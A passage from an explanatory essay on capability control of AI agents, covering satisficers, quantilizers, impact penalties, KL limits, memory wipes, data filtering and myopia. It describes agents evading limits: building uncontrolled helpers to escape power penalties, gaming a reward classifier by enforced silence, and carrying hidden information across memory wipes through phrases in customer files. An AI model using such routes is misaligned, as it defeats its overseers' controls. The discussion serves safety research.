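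A satisficer may even have to turn itself into a maximiser to meet its target. One commenter imagines a satisficer that wants an expected 9 paperclips from a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and if it turns those down, it gets 10. The satisficer knows that it will accept the 9, so its expected total is (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would turn down the 9 and expect (8 + 10) / 2 = 9, so the satisficer can meet its target by becoming a maximiser before the game starts. It could instead choose its whole strategy in advance and stick to it, but then it would already act like a maximiser in this game.

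Other commenters reply that the problem is Armstrong's definition of a satisficer. His agent would accept a gamble with a $10^{-100}$ chance of producing $10^{101}$ paperclips, because the expected number is 10, and most people wouldn't call that being content with enough. These commenters would have the agent count any total above 9 as 9, which makes the gamble almost worthless. But this agent is still a maximiser with a cap on what it can gain, so it would keep recounting its paperclips, like the agent that wanted only ten.

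An agent could instead value only totals between 8 and 11 paperclips, which would give it a reason not to build a helper that makes them without limit. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* develops a related idea, in which the agent aims to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target.

Armstrong shows that a satisficer's rule allows it to build a maximiser. Whether it does depends on how it chooses between acceptable plans, which the rule doesn't specify. If it takes the simplest plan, the danger is serious. A helper that gathers resources may also keep working after the satisficer has met its goal.

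### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a limit on effort that handles helpers better. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design, which Taylor called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as how likely a person is to take each possible action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. With $q = 1$ it imitates the person, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

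Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the person takes action $a$, and $P(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up what is left by $1/q$, so no action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely:

$$P(a) \leq \frac{p(a)}{q}$$

If $c(a)$ is the harm that each action does, which can't be negative, we can multiply both sides by $c(a)$ and add up over all the actions:

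$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times what it would be if the person acted. Suppose $q$ is 0.01 and the person has a one in a million chance of doing something catastrophic. The quantilizer's chance is at most 100 times as high, or 1 in 10,000, and it reaches that figure only if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1 percent. The bound holds even if the developer doesn't know which actions are catastrophic, and this is a big advantage over a list of forbidden plans.

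The same bound applies to building a helper. If a person doing the task would build a maximiser one time in a million, a quantilizer will do so at most one time in 10,000, however high the maximiser's expected score is. MIRI points out that maximising isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, even though it may be a good way to satisfice.

The protection depends on how the people in the base distribution behave. If they are programmers who hand one task in ten to an AI agent, the bound on the probability of delegation is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. Since no probability can be higher than 1, this bound rules out nothing.

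A series of decisions can also defeat the limit. Imagine that building a dangerous helper takes three steps, each of which a person would take one time in a hundred, so that by chance a person would complete all three one time in a million. If the quantilizer chooses a whole plan at once, its risk is at most 1 in 10,000. If it chooses each step separately, the chance of each can rise from 1 percent to 100 percent, so it might build the helper every time. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

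Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions have large hidden effects, both good and bad. A phone call slightly changes when people start driving, so it may prevent about as many accidents as it causes. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could cause up to 100 times as many accidents as ordinary calls do, without preventing any more.

Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) works out when the guarantee is useful. It assumes a teacher who might forget to mention a danger but wouldn't often cause that danger when doing the task. Quantilizing then works best if an action can turn out much worse than it looks but not much better. If the hidden harm of every action is limited, maximising may work better. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation offers any guarantee. Carey thinks general, autonomous tasks usually fall into this last group, and that it is unclear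 whether any important task suits a quantilizer.

### Impact penalties

Developers might instead let an agent pursue its goal but penalise it for changing the world too much. One version penalises changes in how well the agent could achieve some other goal, which serves as a measure of its power. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong shows how an agent can get around this penalty by building a helper.

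He uses a robot that moves around a grid and gets a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. A red button represents power that the developers don't want the robot to gain. The robot starts eight moves from the red button and gets a penalty whenever it could reach that button in fewer than eight. The short route to the blue button takes 9 moves but passes close to the red one, so the robot takes a winding route of 28 moves.

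The robot also has the parts to build a helper robot, which it can send along the short route while it stays where it is. The helper passes within one move of the red button, but the penalty measures how quickly the first robot could reach the button, which is still eight moves away. If each move of delay reduces the reward by a tenth, the long route is worth $0.9^{28}$, or about 0.05. The short route is worth $0.9^{14}$, or about 0.23, counting the five moves spent building the helper.

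The limit also gives the first robot a reason to create a helper that nobody controls. If the robot could order the helper onto the red button, the helper's position would count as the robot's power, and the penalty would apply. To avoid the penalty, the robot has to build a helper that won't obey it.

Other ways of calculating the penalty can be weaker still. Some compare the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on that turn. The robot can program its helper to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. Because of the pause, building the helper doesn't change how soon the robot could reach the red button. The robot then does nothing forever, so it never incurs a penalty, whatever the helper does.

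Including the helper's power in the calculation would be hard because the developers would need to define a helper in advance. Armstrong points out that a helper could be as simple as a boulder rolling towards the blue button. The boulder can't turn towards the red button because of its momentum, much as a robot might be unable to turn because of its programming, and it isn't clear why the calculation should treat them differently.

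The agent can avoid the penalty without a helper. The penalty measures what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future choices. For example, a robot that disables its ability to turn can walk straight past the red button without penalty, because it can no longer step onto it.

Some of the protection survives. In the version where the robot compares its power with what it had at the start, a helper can pass the red button but can't press it without a penalty, so the rule now limits only the use of that power. A penalty for losing an ability also holds up better. If the robot gives its only pair of legs to an independent helper, it is penalized because it can no longer reach the red button. It can avoid this penalty only by building a helper that still follows its orders.

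### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models commonly use a limit related to quantilizing. When they apply reinforcement learning to a base model, which has only learned to predict human text, they penalise the new model for moving too far from the base. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

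Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the new model takes action $a$, and $\beta(a)$ is the probability that the base model does. If the new model always takes an action that the base model would take one time in 22,026, the divergence is $\ln 22026$, or about 10 nats. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ diverges from its base by at most about 4.6 nats.

If the base were a person who would never do a certain thing, any limit on this distance would rule it out, because the divergence would be infinite. But developers don't have the person's true probabilities, only a model that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that using such a model can make the limit far weaker.

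The imitator in their proof considers every computable explanation of how the person behaves and gives more weight to shorter ones. Any explanation that has fitted the person's behaviour so far has a twin that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, such as the first time it snows in July, and then predicts whatever actions earn the most reward. Past data doesn't favour either one, because their predictions have been the same so far. The twin gets less weight only because it needs extra code. If that code is $\Delta$ bits long, the twin has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.

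The length of the extra code is

$$\Delta = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi)$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something. $U$ is the measure of reward, $E$ is the new event, and $v\xi$ is the value the agent wants to reach multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to everything so far. The constant $d$ covers the code that searches for a plan. Once the event has happened, an agent can follow the reward-seeking twin at a total cost of about $\Delta$ bits.

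That divergence doesn't grow with the length of the agent's life. If $\Delta$ is 1,000 bits and the agent then takes a million actions, the divergence averages a thousandth of a bit per action, which developers might easily overlook. More training data barely helps. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest remaining one rises more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

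Cohen and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in a real language model. They trained an agent based on the Mixtral model to play a teacher, and rewarded it when an automatic classifier judged the student's replies to be positive. They gave the agent a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student said nothing too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model assigned a high probability to more silence, so staying silent used very little of the remaining budget.

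With a budget of 10 nats, the agent kept the silence going less reliably, but it still used most of the budget trying. Longer conversations didn't reduce the problem. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85 percent.

The experiment shows that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would almost never choose. It doesn't test whether the best plans for earning reward are themselves simple, and the proof uses an ideal imitator that nobody could run. But a real agent might use its budget on a helper much as the teacher used it on silence. Writing and starting the program would count against the budget once, but the helper's later actions wouldn't count if the limit compared only the agent's own actions with the base model's.

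Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models put the chance that the person would delete a backup at 10, 5 and 0 percent, the imitator uses 0, and no finite budget lets the agent delete it. When the models disagree, the probabilities of the actions add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability.

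As long as the set includes the correct model, this limit is at least as strict as one based on the actual person. If the person would never build an unsupervised maximiser, the agent never will. The agent also asks for help less often as it learns. However, nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator, and staying this close to human behaviour could limit an agent's performance.

### Changes that make an agent worse

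The arguments so far concern agents that change themselves in ways that serve their aims, but an agent that makes mistakes may also change itself for the worse. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that the ability to self-modify is harmless for a perfectly rational agent that judges its future by its present goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that it isn't harmless for an agent that sometimes chooses slightly worse actions than it could.

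Suppose the agent can gain at most 1 unit of value per step and has a discount factor of $\gamma$. Its choices may cost it up to $\varepsilon$ in total, as measured from the start. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start, so the agent may accept any loss for which $\gamma^{t-1}\delta \leq \varepsilon$. The most it can lose, measured from step $t$, is therefore

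$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where $1/(1-\gamma)$ is all the value it could ever gain from that point. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the possible loss is about 0.1 after 22 steps and 1 after 44. After 66 steps it is 10, which is everything. The agent can accept a rewrite today that will make it useless later, because it hardly cares about what happens that far ahead. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the agent can lose everything after only 8 steps.

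This is a particular problem for limits on effort, since an agent that settles for slightly less than the best is often what the developers wanted. It also counts against the idea that self-modification always makes agents more rational. The agent could drift into incompetence or lose the habits that kept it safe.

Tětek and colleagues found no such decline in agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs, aims or discount factors. Suppose an agent misjudges the value of each step by up to 0.001, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. It can lose at most 0.02, and this limit doesn't grow over time, because the agent never chooses a rewrite that looks worse to it. This is consistent with the example of the agent that thinks 51 is prime, because that agent builds a successor that forms its own beliefs, whereas the agent Tětek and colleagues studied can change how it acts but not what it believes.

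These are worst cases, and many imperfect agents might never get near them. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite itself freely and that nobody corrects it. They also leave open whether an agent that knew about its own mistakes would be more reluctant to make changes. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a technical note on agents that can't perfectly predict their own later choices, finds that such errors add to the result instead of multiplying, but remain an obstacle unless they shrink to zero as the agent learns.

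Some coding agents already edit their own code, producing a branching family of versions. Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied such agents in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found that a version's score on programming tests doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement. A developer who tests one version may therefore learn little about what its descendants will be able to do.

### What the agent has to be like already

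Whether a limit lasts depends on both the limit and the agent it applies to.

| Limit | Does it last? | What the argument assumes about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A built-in false belief | Not in a successor that forms its own beliefs | It is rational apart from this one flaw |
| Causal decision theory | Only for predictions made before the rewrite | It can foresee predictors and rewrite itself |
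| A target score | No, unless the rule also excludes maximisers | It compares plans and can build a maximiser |
| Quantilizing | Yes, for a single decision where people rarely build such helpers | It follows the quantilizing rule exactly |
| A penalty for gaining power | Mostly not | It plans around the penalty and can build a helper that it doesn't control |
| A penalty for losing an ability | Yes, when compared with the starting position | It plans around the penalty |
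| Staying close to a learned imitation | Not reliably in new situations | It is a strong optimiser, and its imitator is unsure what people would do |
| Staying close to a cautious imitation | Yes, if one of the imitator's models is correct | It refuses to act or asks for help when the models disagree |

In every row, the agent already chooses between plans or policies, so these arguments, like Omohundro's, don't apply to the bird classifier.

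For a planner, the safest approach may be to limit both its effort and what it can build. A satisficer can't hand its work to a maximiser if it has no permission to run new programs and no computer to run them on. The developer then has to make sure the satisficer can't find a substitute for either.

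## Can the environment supply what a system was denied?

Developers usually limit a system's memory, knowledge or concepts by changing the system itself. They build it without a memory, remove documents from its training data, or choose a hypothesis class that can't represent certain things. These limits can fail because the system's surroundings can supply what it lacks, much as people use shopping lists to remember things and look up what they don't know.

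### A robot that may have used its arms as a memory

In his 2019 post, Krueger mentioned an example he only half remembered, in which a reinforcement learner without memory learned to store information in its environment. One commenter recalled a simulated robot that kept information in the position of its arms when its designers periodically wiped its memory. Another found the source, OpenAI's 2017 blog post introducing Roboschool, a free set of simulated environments for training robots.

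In one of these environments, a humanoid robot ran towards a flag that kept moving to random positions, while white cubes flew at the robot and knocked it off course. The robot never had a memory, and a neural network chose each movement only from what the robot could sense at that moment. OpenAI wrote that "in some cases the agent uses its arms to store information".

Suppose a cube hits the robot from the left and the robot raises its left arm. A moment later the cube is gone, but the arm is still up, and the robot can sense that. If leaning left helps it recover from the blow, it can learn during training to lean left whenever its left arm is up. The arm's position then serves as a memory of the blow, although nothing in the robot or the training process represents the idea of remembering.

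OpenAI offered this as a belief and described no test of it. One test would be to move the robot's arms mid-run and see whether it then behaves as if something different had just happened.

### Memory that researchers put outside the learner

Other researchers had already built systems designed to remember in this way. In 1999, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave memoryless learners a bit that they could set to 1 or 0 and see at every step. Their paper, *Learning Policies with External Memory*, compares this to tying a string around a finger.

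In one task Peshkin and colleagues studied, a cart collects a load at the right end of a track and delivers it to the left end. The cart can't see whether it is loaded, and the places in between look the same in both directions. If it always makes the same choice there, it can't complete both halves of the trip. With one bit, it can complete both by setting the bit at the left end, clearing it at the right end, and driving right whenever the bit is 1 and left whenever it is 0. On a track with five locations, both learning algorithms they tried usually found the shortest trip, but occasionally lost it again.

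*The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) explains why this approach didn't work on harder problems. Each extra bit doubles the number of things the agent can write, so ten bits give it 1,024 choices at every step. The agent can also write things that aren't true. In one test, an agent has to press a button to turn off an invisible force before it can climb to a cookie. One bit is enough to record whether the force is off. But if the agent records that the force is off before pressing the button, it will act as if the way to the cookie is clear, which makes learning unstable. Two standard algorithms never learned to use the bit consistently.

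Toro Icarte and colleagues gave agents a memory that can hold only real observations. At each step, the agent chooses whether to save what it sees. These agents usually learned from fewer examples than agents with a standard built-in memory, and solved some problems that the standard agents couldn't.

An external memory can be at least as useful as an internal one. Records of real events seem easier for learners to use than a blank notepad, and workplaces are full of such records, including logs, sent messages and edited files. If a developer wipes an AI agent's memory after each task but lets it keep reading and writing those files, the wipe may achieve very little.

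### Artifacts

Peshkin and Toro Icarte gave their agents a memory to use. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026), Martin, Mince and colleagues asked whether ordinary surroundings can serve as a memory when nobody designed them to.

They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees an earlier, different one. If $O_t$ is what the agent observes at time $t$, then $o$ is an artifact of $o'$ when there is an earlier time $t'$ such that

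$$P(O_{t'} = o' \mid O_t = o) = 1$$

Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page to mark her place. When she later sees the folded page, she can be sure that she saw it unfolded before. A footprint doesn't qualify if a stranger might have left it, because the definition requires certainty.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent needs to remember less when its history contains an artifact. Let $H$ be the agent's history, and let $H'$ be the same history without the earlier observation that the artifact reveals. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing $Y$ tells us about $X$. Their theorem is

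$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H')$$

In other words, the agent can forget the earlier observation and still predict its next one equally well. The proof splits the information in the full history into two parts:

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H') + I(O_{t+1}; O_{t'} \mid H')$$

The last term is what the forgotten observation would add for an agent that still has the rest of its history. Since the artifact already reveals that observation, the term is zero. If a history contains several artifacts that reveal different observations, the agent can forget one observation per artifact.

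### The grid experiment

Martin and colleagues then tested simple learners on a 13-by-13 grid. Each cell has its own faint pattern of black and white pixels. The learner has to find a goal it can't see. Each time it arrives, it gets a reward of 1 and goes back to the start. Some versions of the grid also show a path or a set of shapes, and one version shows only the faint patterns.

Most of the results come from linear learners, which are among the simplest in the field. A linear learner multiplies each input pixel by a number, called a weight, and adds up the results to estimate how good an action is. It has a separate set of weights for each of its four actions and no memory of earlier steps. Martin and colleagues varied the number of weights per action from 16 to 576 and ran each condition 30 times from different random starting points. The table gives the average number of times the learner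 reached the goal.

| What is visible | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path from a random walk | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Geometric landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The learner's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

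A learner with 16 weights and a visible shortest path reached the goal more than three times as often as one with 64 weights and no visible path. Martin and colleagues count this as external memory, because the surroundings made up for weights the learner didn't have.

The comparison is complicated because the smaller learners also see less. A learner with 16 weights gets only the 16 pixels at the centre of its cell. About a tenth of the pixels in each pattern are black, so if they are scattered independently, roughly 31 of the 169 cells will look blank to it. A painted line therefore helps such a learner tell where it is as well as remember. The shortest path is also more like a signpost than a memory, because the learner didn't make it and it leads to a goal the learner may not have found yet.

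The random path is more informative because a learner can't reach the goal just by following it. A learner with 256 weights and a random path still did better than one with 400 weights and no path. The learner probably uses the path to tell similar places apart. Visible paths and landmarks also helped some neural networks, though by less.

The most relevant condition for capability control is the last one, in which the learner leaves a gradually fading trail as it moves, so it both writes and reads the record. Learners of every size scored higher on average with the trail than with no path, but only the one with 256 weights passed Martin and colleagues' test for external memory. It reached the goal 7,599 times, compared with 6,434 for a learner with 400 weights and no trail. This comparison is weak, because without a trail the learner with 400 weights did slightly worse than the one with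 256. The evidence that agents benefit from records they make themselves is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they benefit from records they find.

### A boundary in the wrong place

Krueger expected convergent rationality to lead systems to draw on resources in their surroundings, among other things. The grid learners did this, but they didn't become more rational. A linear learner can't form a plan or represent the idea of a memory. Reward strengthened whatever weights led to the goal, and some of those weights happened to respond to the trail, though nobody rewarded the learner for leaving or following one.

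This makes the learner more like the dog that lifts the latch by pawing at it than the teenager who borrows a key. The designers had treated only the weights as part of the system, but some of what it needed was on the floor of the grid. Such cases are poor evidence for Krueger's thesis, but they still show that limits on memory can fail even when a system isn't highly capable, since a learner with 16 weights can get around one.

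To find out whether a memory limit works, a developer has to look for anything the system can change now and observe later. Suppose a company wipes its customer-service agent's memory after every conversation, but the agent ends each customer's file with one of eight polite phrases and can read all the files. Each choice of phrase can carry three bits, so a hundred files can carry 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of ordinary text. The agent may never use this channel, but the wipe doesn't close it. The company could close it by having a separate program write the phrases, or by letting the agent read only the file it is working on.

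### Removing knowledge from the training data

Limits on knowledge raise the same problem. A language model learns most of its facts from an enormous collection of text, so a developer can try to keep it ignorant of a dangerous subject by removing the relevant documents before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology facts that are fairly harmless themselves but indicate whether a model has learned more dangerous material.

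The filter works in two stages. A program first searches every document for words on a blocklist and flags those that contain enough of them. About 92 percent of documents are not flagged and go straight into the training data. A small language model then reads the flagged documents and removes those that seem to be about the unwanted subject. This takes less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. A stricter version skips the second stage and removes every flagged document.

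O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and filtered one subject out of the training data for some of them. On questions about that subject that didn't list possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. When researchers deliberately retrained the filtered models on the missing subject, the filtering held up for as many as 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred. This is probably because later safeguards hide knowledge that the model still has, while a filtered model never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is still not very much retraining in absolute terms.

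Researchers have since made relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting such text. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

Ignorance is also hard to measure. On the original version of the test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Even then, their filtered models did better when they could compare several answers than when they couldn't.

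Besides withholding knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on false biology, much as a developer might give an agent a false belief about its network connection. This added no clear protection and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and that documents written one at a time didn't form a consistent false picture.

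Filtering may work only for certain kinds of knowledge. Other teams removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into behaving badly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up from almost anything. If they are right, a developer might be able to keep a model from learning the properties of a particular virus, but removing stories that contain lies wouldn't keep the model from learning to deceive people.

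### What a filter misses

A filter can remove only the documents it identifies. If half a million documents in a collection discuss an unwanted subject and the filter catches 99 percent of them, the model will still be trained on 5,000. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labelling on this scale as the main difficulty. It describes methods that steer unwanted knowledge into particular parts of the network during training, so that developers can delete those parts afterwards. One method worked even when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples, a rate at which filtering fails.

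Unwanted material also turns up inside ordinary documents. A long history of medicine might contain one dangerous paragraph, and a developer who removes the whole document loses the rest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual words and word fragments instead. It also notes that early language models sometimes had knowledge that didn't seem to be in their training data.

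### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

One explanation for such surprises is that a model can work out a fact that no document states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by giving Paris an invented name, City 50337. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of short statements giving the distance or direction between City 50337 and a known city, such as Sydney. They did the same for four other cities. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so the model couldn't copy the name of a near neighbour.

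Each statement gives the hidden city's distance from one known city, which only places it somewhere on a circle around that city. A second distance gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a third distance usually shows which point is right. Treutlein and colleagues had made the distances slightly inaccurate, and the model had to combine many of them with the geography it already knew.

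When the researchers asked the trained model what City 50337 was, without showing it the distances again or letting it reason in writing, it named the correct city 56 percent of the time on average across the five cities. It could also answer questions about the country and its food. In another task, they trained models on the results of individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 percent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. After training, 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models gave probabilities that let the researchers tell which of these two coins each model had trained on.

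A filter that checks one document at a time would miss hints like these, because no single document states the fact. To remove it, the developer would have to work out which harmless statements together reveal it, and delete enough of them. This supports Bostrom's doubt that people can tell which data are narrow.

The ability was unreliable in 2024. GPT-3.5 did poorly on more complicated patterns, and Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way. They had also built datasets full of relevant hints, whereas ordinary training data contains a few hints among much irrelevant text. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related ability, in which language models trained on examples of a certain behaviour can then describe it. Today's models are far more capable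 than GPT-4, so the reassurance from 2024 is out of date.

A model can make such inferences without having the goal of finding the missing fact. Knowing that City 50337 is Paris makes the next distance easier to predict, and training strengthens whatever improves prediction. A better predictor should therefore recover more of what a filter removes, even if it never becomes an agent. Krueger worried that limits would weaken as systems became more rational, but better prediction alone can weaken filtering.

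Inference can recover only facts that leave traces. If someone chooses the combination of a safe by rolling dice and never writes it down, the combination has no connection with anything in the training data, so no system can infer it, however capable. Drexler had this kind of limit in mind. Scientific facts are harder to hide, because they have causes and effects that many other documents describe.

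### What search restores

A model doesn't have to infer a missing fact if it can look it up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when given the summary. Filtering had removed the facts but not the reading ability and general knowledge the models needed to use them.

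Another safeguard, called circuit breaking, partly closes this gap. It disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, so the model has trouble answering even when the answer is in the text it is given. Models with both safeguards withstood more kinds of attack than models with either one alone, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried resisted every attack.

They add that when a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could usually find it with the same tool, so the model may not help that person much. This is reassuring about people misusing the model, but less so about an AI agent acting for its own purposes, because then the agent's own access to the information is the problem.

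Knowledge limits are therefore partly limits on access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running models on its own computers could train a model without the sensitive facts, keep them in a separate database, and connect the model to it only for trusted users. The company would then have to protect the connection, which is easier to inspect than billions of parameters.

### Can a capable agent lack a model of its world?

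Restricting the hypothesis class is a deeper limit than removing documents, because the developer tries to make the system unable to represent part of the world. A theorem suggests that this could also narrow the range of goals the system can achieve. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. They assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment and that its chance of achieving each goal is close to the best possible.

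The proof uses an agent's choices to work out what it expects to happen. Suppose a door opens 70 percent of the time when the agent pushes it. Before the agent pushes the door 100 times, we have it choose whether to aim for more than $k$ openings or at most $k$. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so it picks "more than $k$" when $k$ is 69 or less and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 70 or more. From where it switches, we can infer that the door opens about 70 percent of the time. By offering similar choices for every action in every situation, we can reconstruct the agent's model of its environment, even if nobody gave it one.

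*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) restates how accurate this reconstruction is. If the agent can handle all goals up to a depth of $n$, where deeper goals need more planning, the error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Goals that are a hundred times deeper therefore reduce the largest possible error to a tenth. The 2026 paper also extends the result to less general agents and to agents that choose some actions at random.

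This puts Bostrom's dilemma about stunting in mathematical terms. A developer can't have a robot that is good at every job in a warehouse but ignorant of how the warehouse works. If the developer chooses a hypothesis class that leaves out how the doors work, either the robot will fail at some jobs that involve the doors, or its behaviour will contain the missing information in some other form.

The theorem still allows a narrower kind of ignorance, because it covers only the environment in which the agent achieves its goals. A warehouse robot needs a model of the doors but not of the company's payroll, and a chess program needs a model of chess but not of the computer it runs on. The theorem doesn't apply to the bird classifier, which has no goals that take several steps. The theorem also shows only that the information is present in the agent's policy, not that the agent consults a separate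 model when it plans or would use the information against its developers.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) explains that the original proof doesn't work if developers try to limit an agent by hiding part of the world from it, because different hidden causes can produce the same observations. Suppose the warehouse lift is slow after five o'clock. The robot can't tell whether a person takes over the controls or a program saves electricity, and it can do its job without knowing. The 2026 paper repairs the argument by focusing on what the agent can predict about its future observations instead of what it knows about hidden causes. A good enough robot must still learn that the lift is slow after five.

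An agent may need only predictions of that kind to get around a limit. The AI in Soares's story got past the reviewers knowing only that long instructions took longer. Its developers had removed the explanation for the delays but left the pattern in place.

The grid experiment points to another weakness in restricting what a learner can represent. The learner with 16 weights could only add up 16 weighted pixels. Its hypothesis class was the same whether or not the shortest path was visible, but it reached the goal reliably only when the path was visible. A developer who tests a restricted system in one setting therefore learns how well the restriction works there, but a more helpful setting could make the same system much more capable.

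## Does a system built to be short-sighted stay short-sighted?

A developer who can't keep a system ignorant may still be able to limit how far ahead it plans. Suppose a news website trains a recommender to predict which article each visitor will click. The recommender can become more accurate by learning more about the visitors, or by making them easier to predict. If it bores everyone with unusual tastes until they leave, the people who stay will be more alike. But this takes weeks to improve accuracy, so a recommender whose only goal is to predict the current click gains nothing from it.

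Myopia is attractive because it also guards against tricks the developer hasn't thought of. A list of forbidden tricks will have gaps, but a fully myopic system has no incentive to use any trick whose benefit comes later. BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, relies on the same idea, except that its horizon is an episode rather than a single step. A myopic system can still change the world by accident. The recommender, for example, may alter its visitors' tastes, but it has no incentive to try.

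### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether myopic learners stay myopic. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives, as when a recommender drives visitors away.

They distinguish three things that people might mean by saying that a learner has an incentive:

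- An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- It is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training.
- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

An incentive is hidden if it is present but not revealed. The news recommender has an incentive to drive people away whenever some visitors are harder to predict than others, and myopic training hides that incentive. The bird classifier also has a hidden incentive to swap its test photographs.

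If a recommender never drives anyone away, the incentive to do so may be hidden from it, or it may be too weak to work out which articles annoy which people. A stronger recommender would stay harmless in the first case but not in the second. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

### A game against one's past self

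In the main test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present move and its previous one.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting earns it 1/2 more now but lowers its next reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore earns −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperating is worthwhile only if the agent's discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.5, meaning that it gives the next step more than half the weight of the present one.

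Krueger and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0, so an agent passes if it defects, because cooperating means giving up reward now to get more later. Agents they trained with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm almost always passed.

The researchers then added an outer loop, a process that selects or tunes learners by their results. They used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as how fast they learn. Many learners still came to cooperate, even though each had a $\gamma$ of 0 and the outer loop used only the reward on the last step of each interval.

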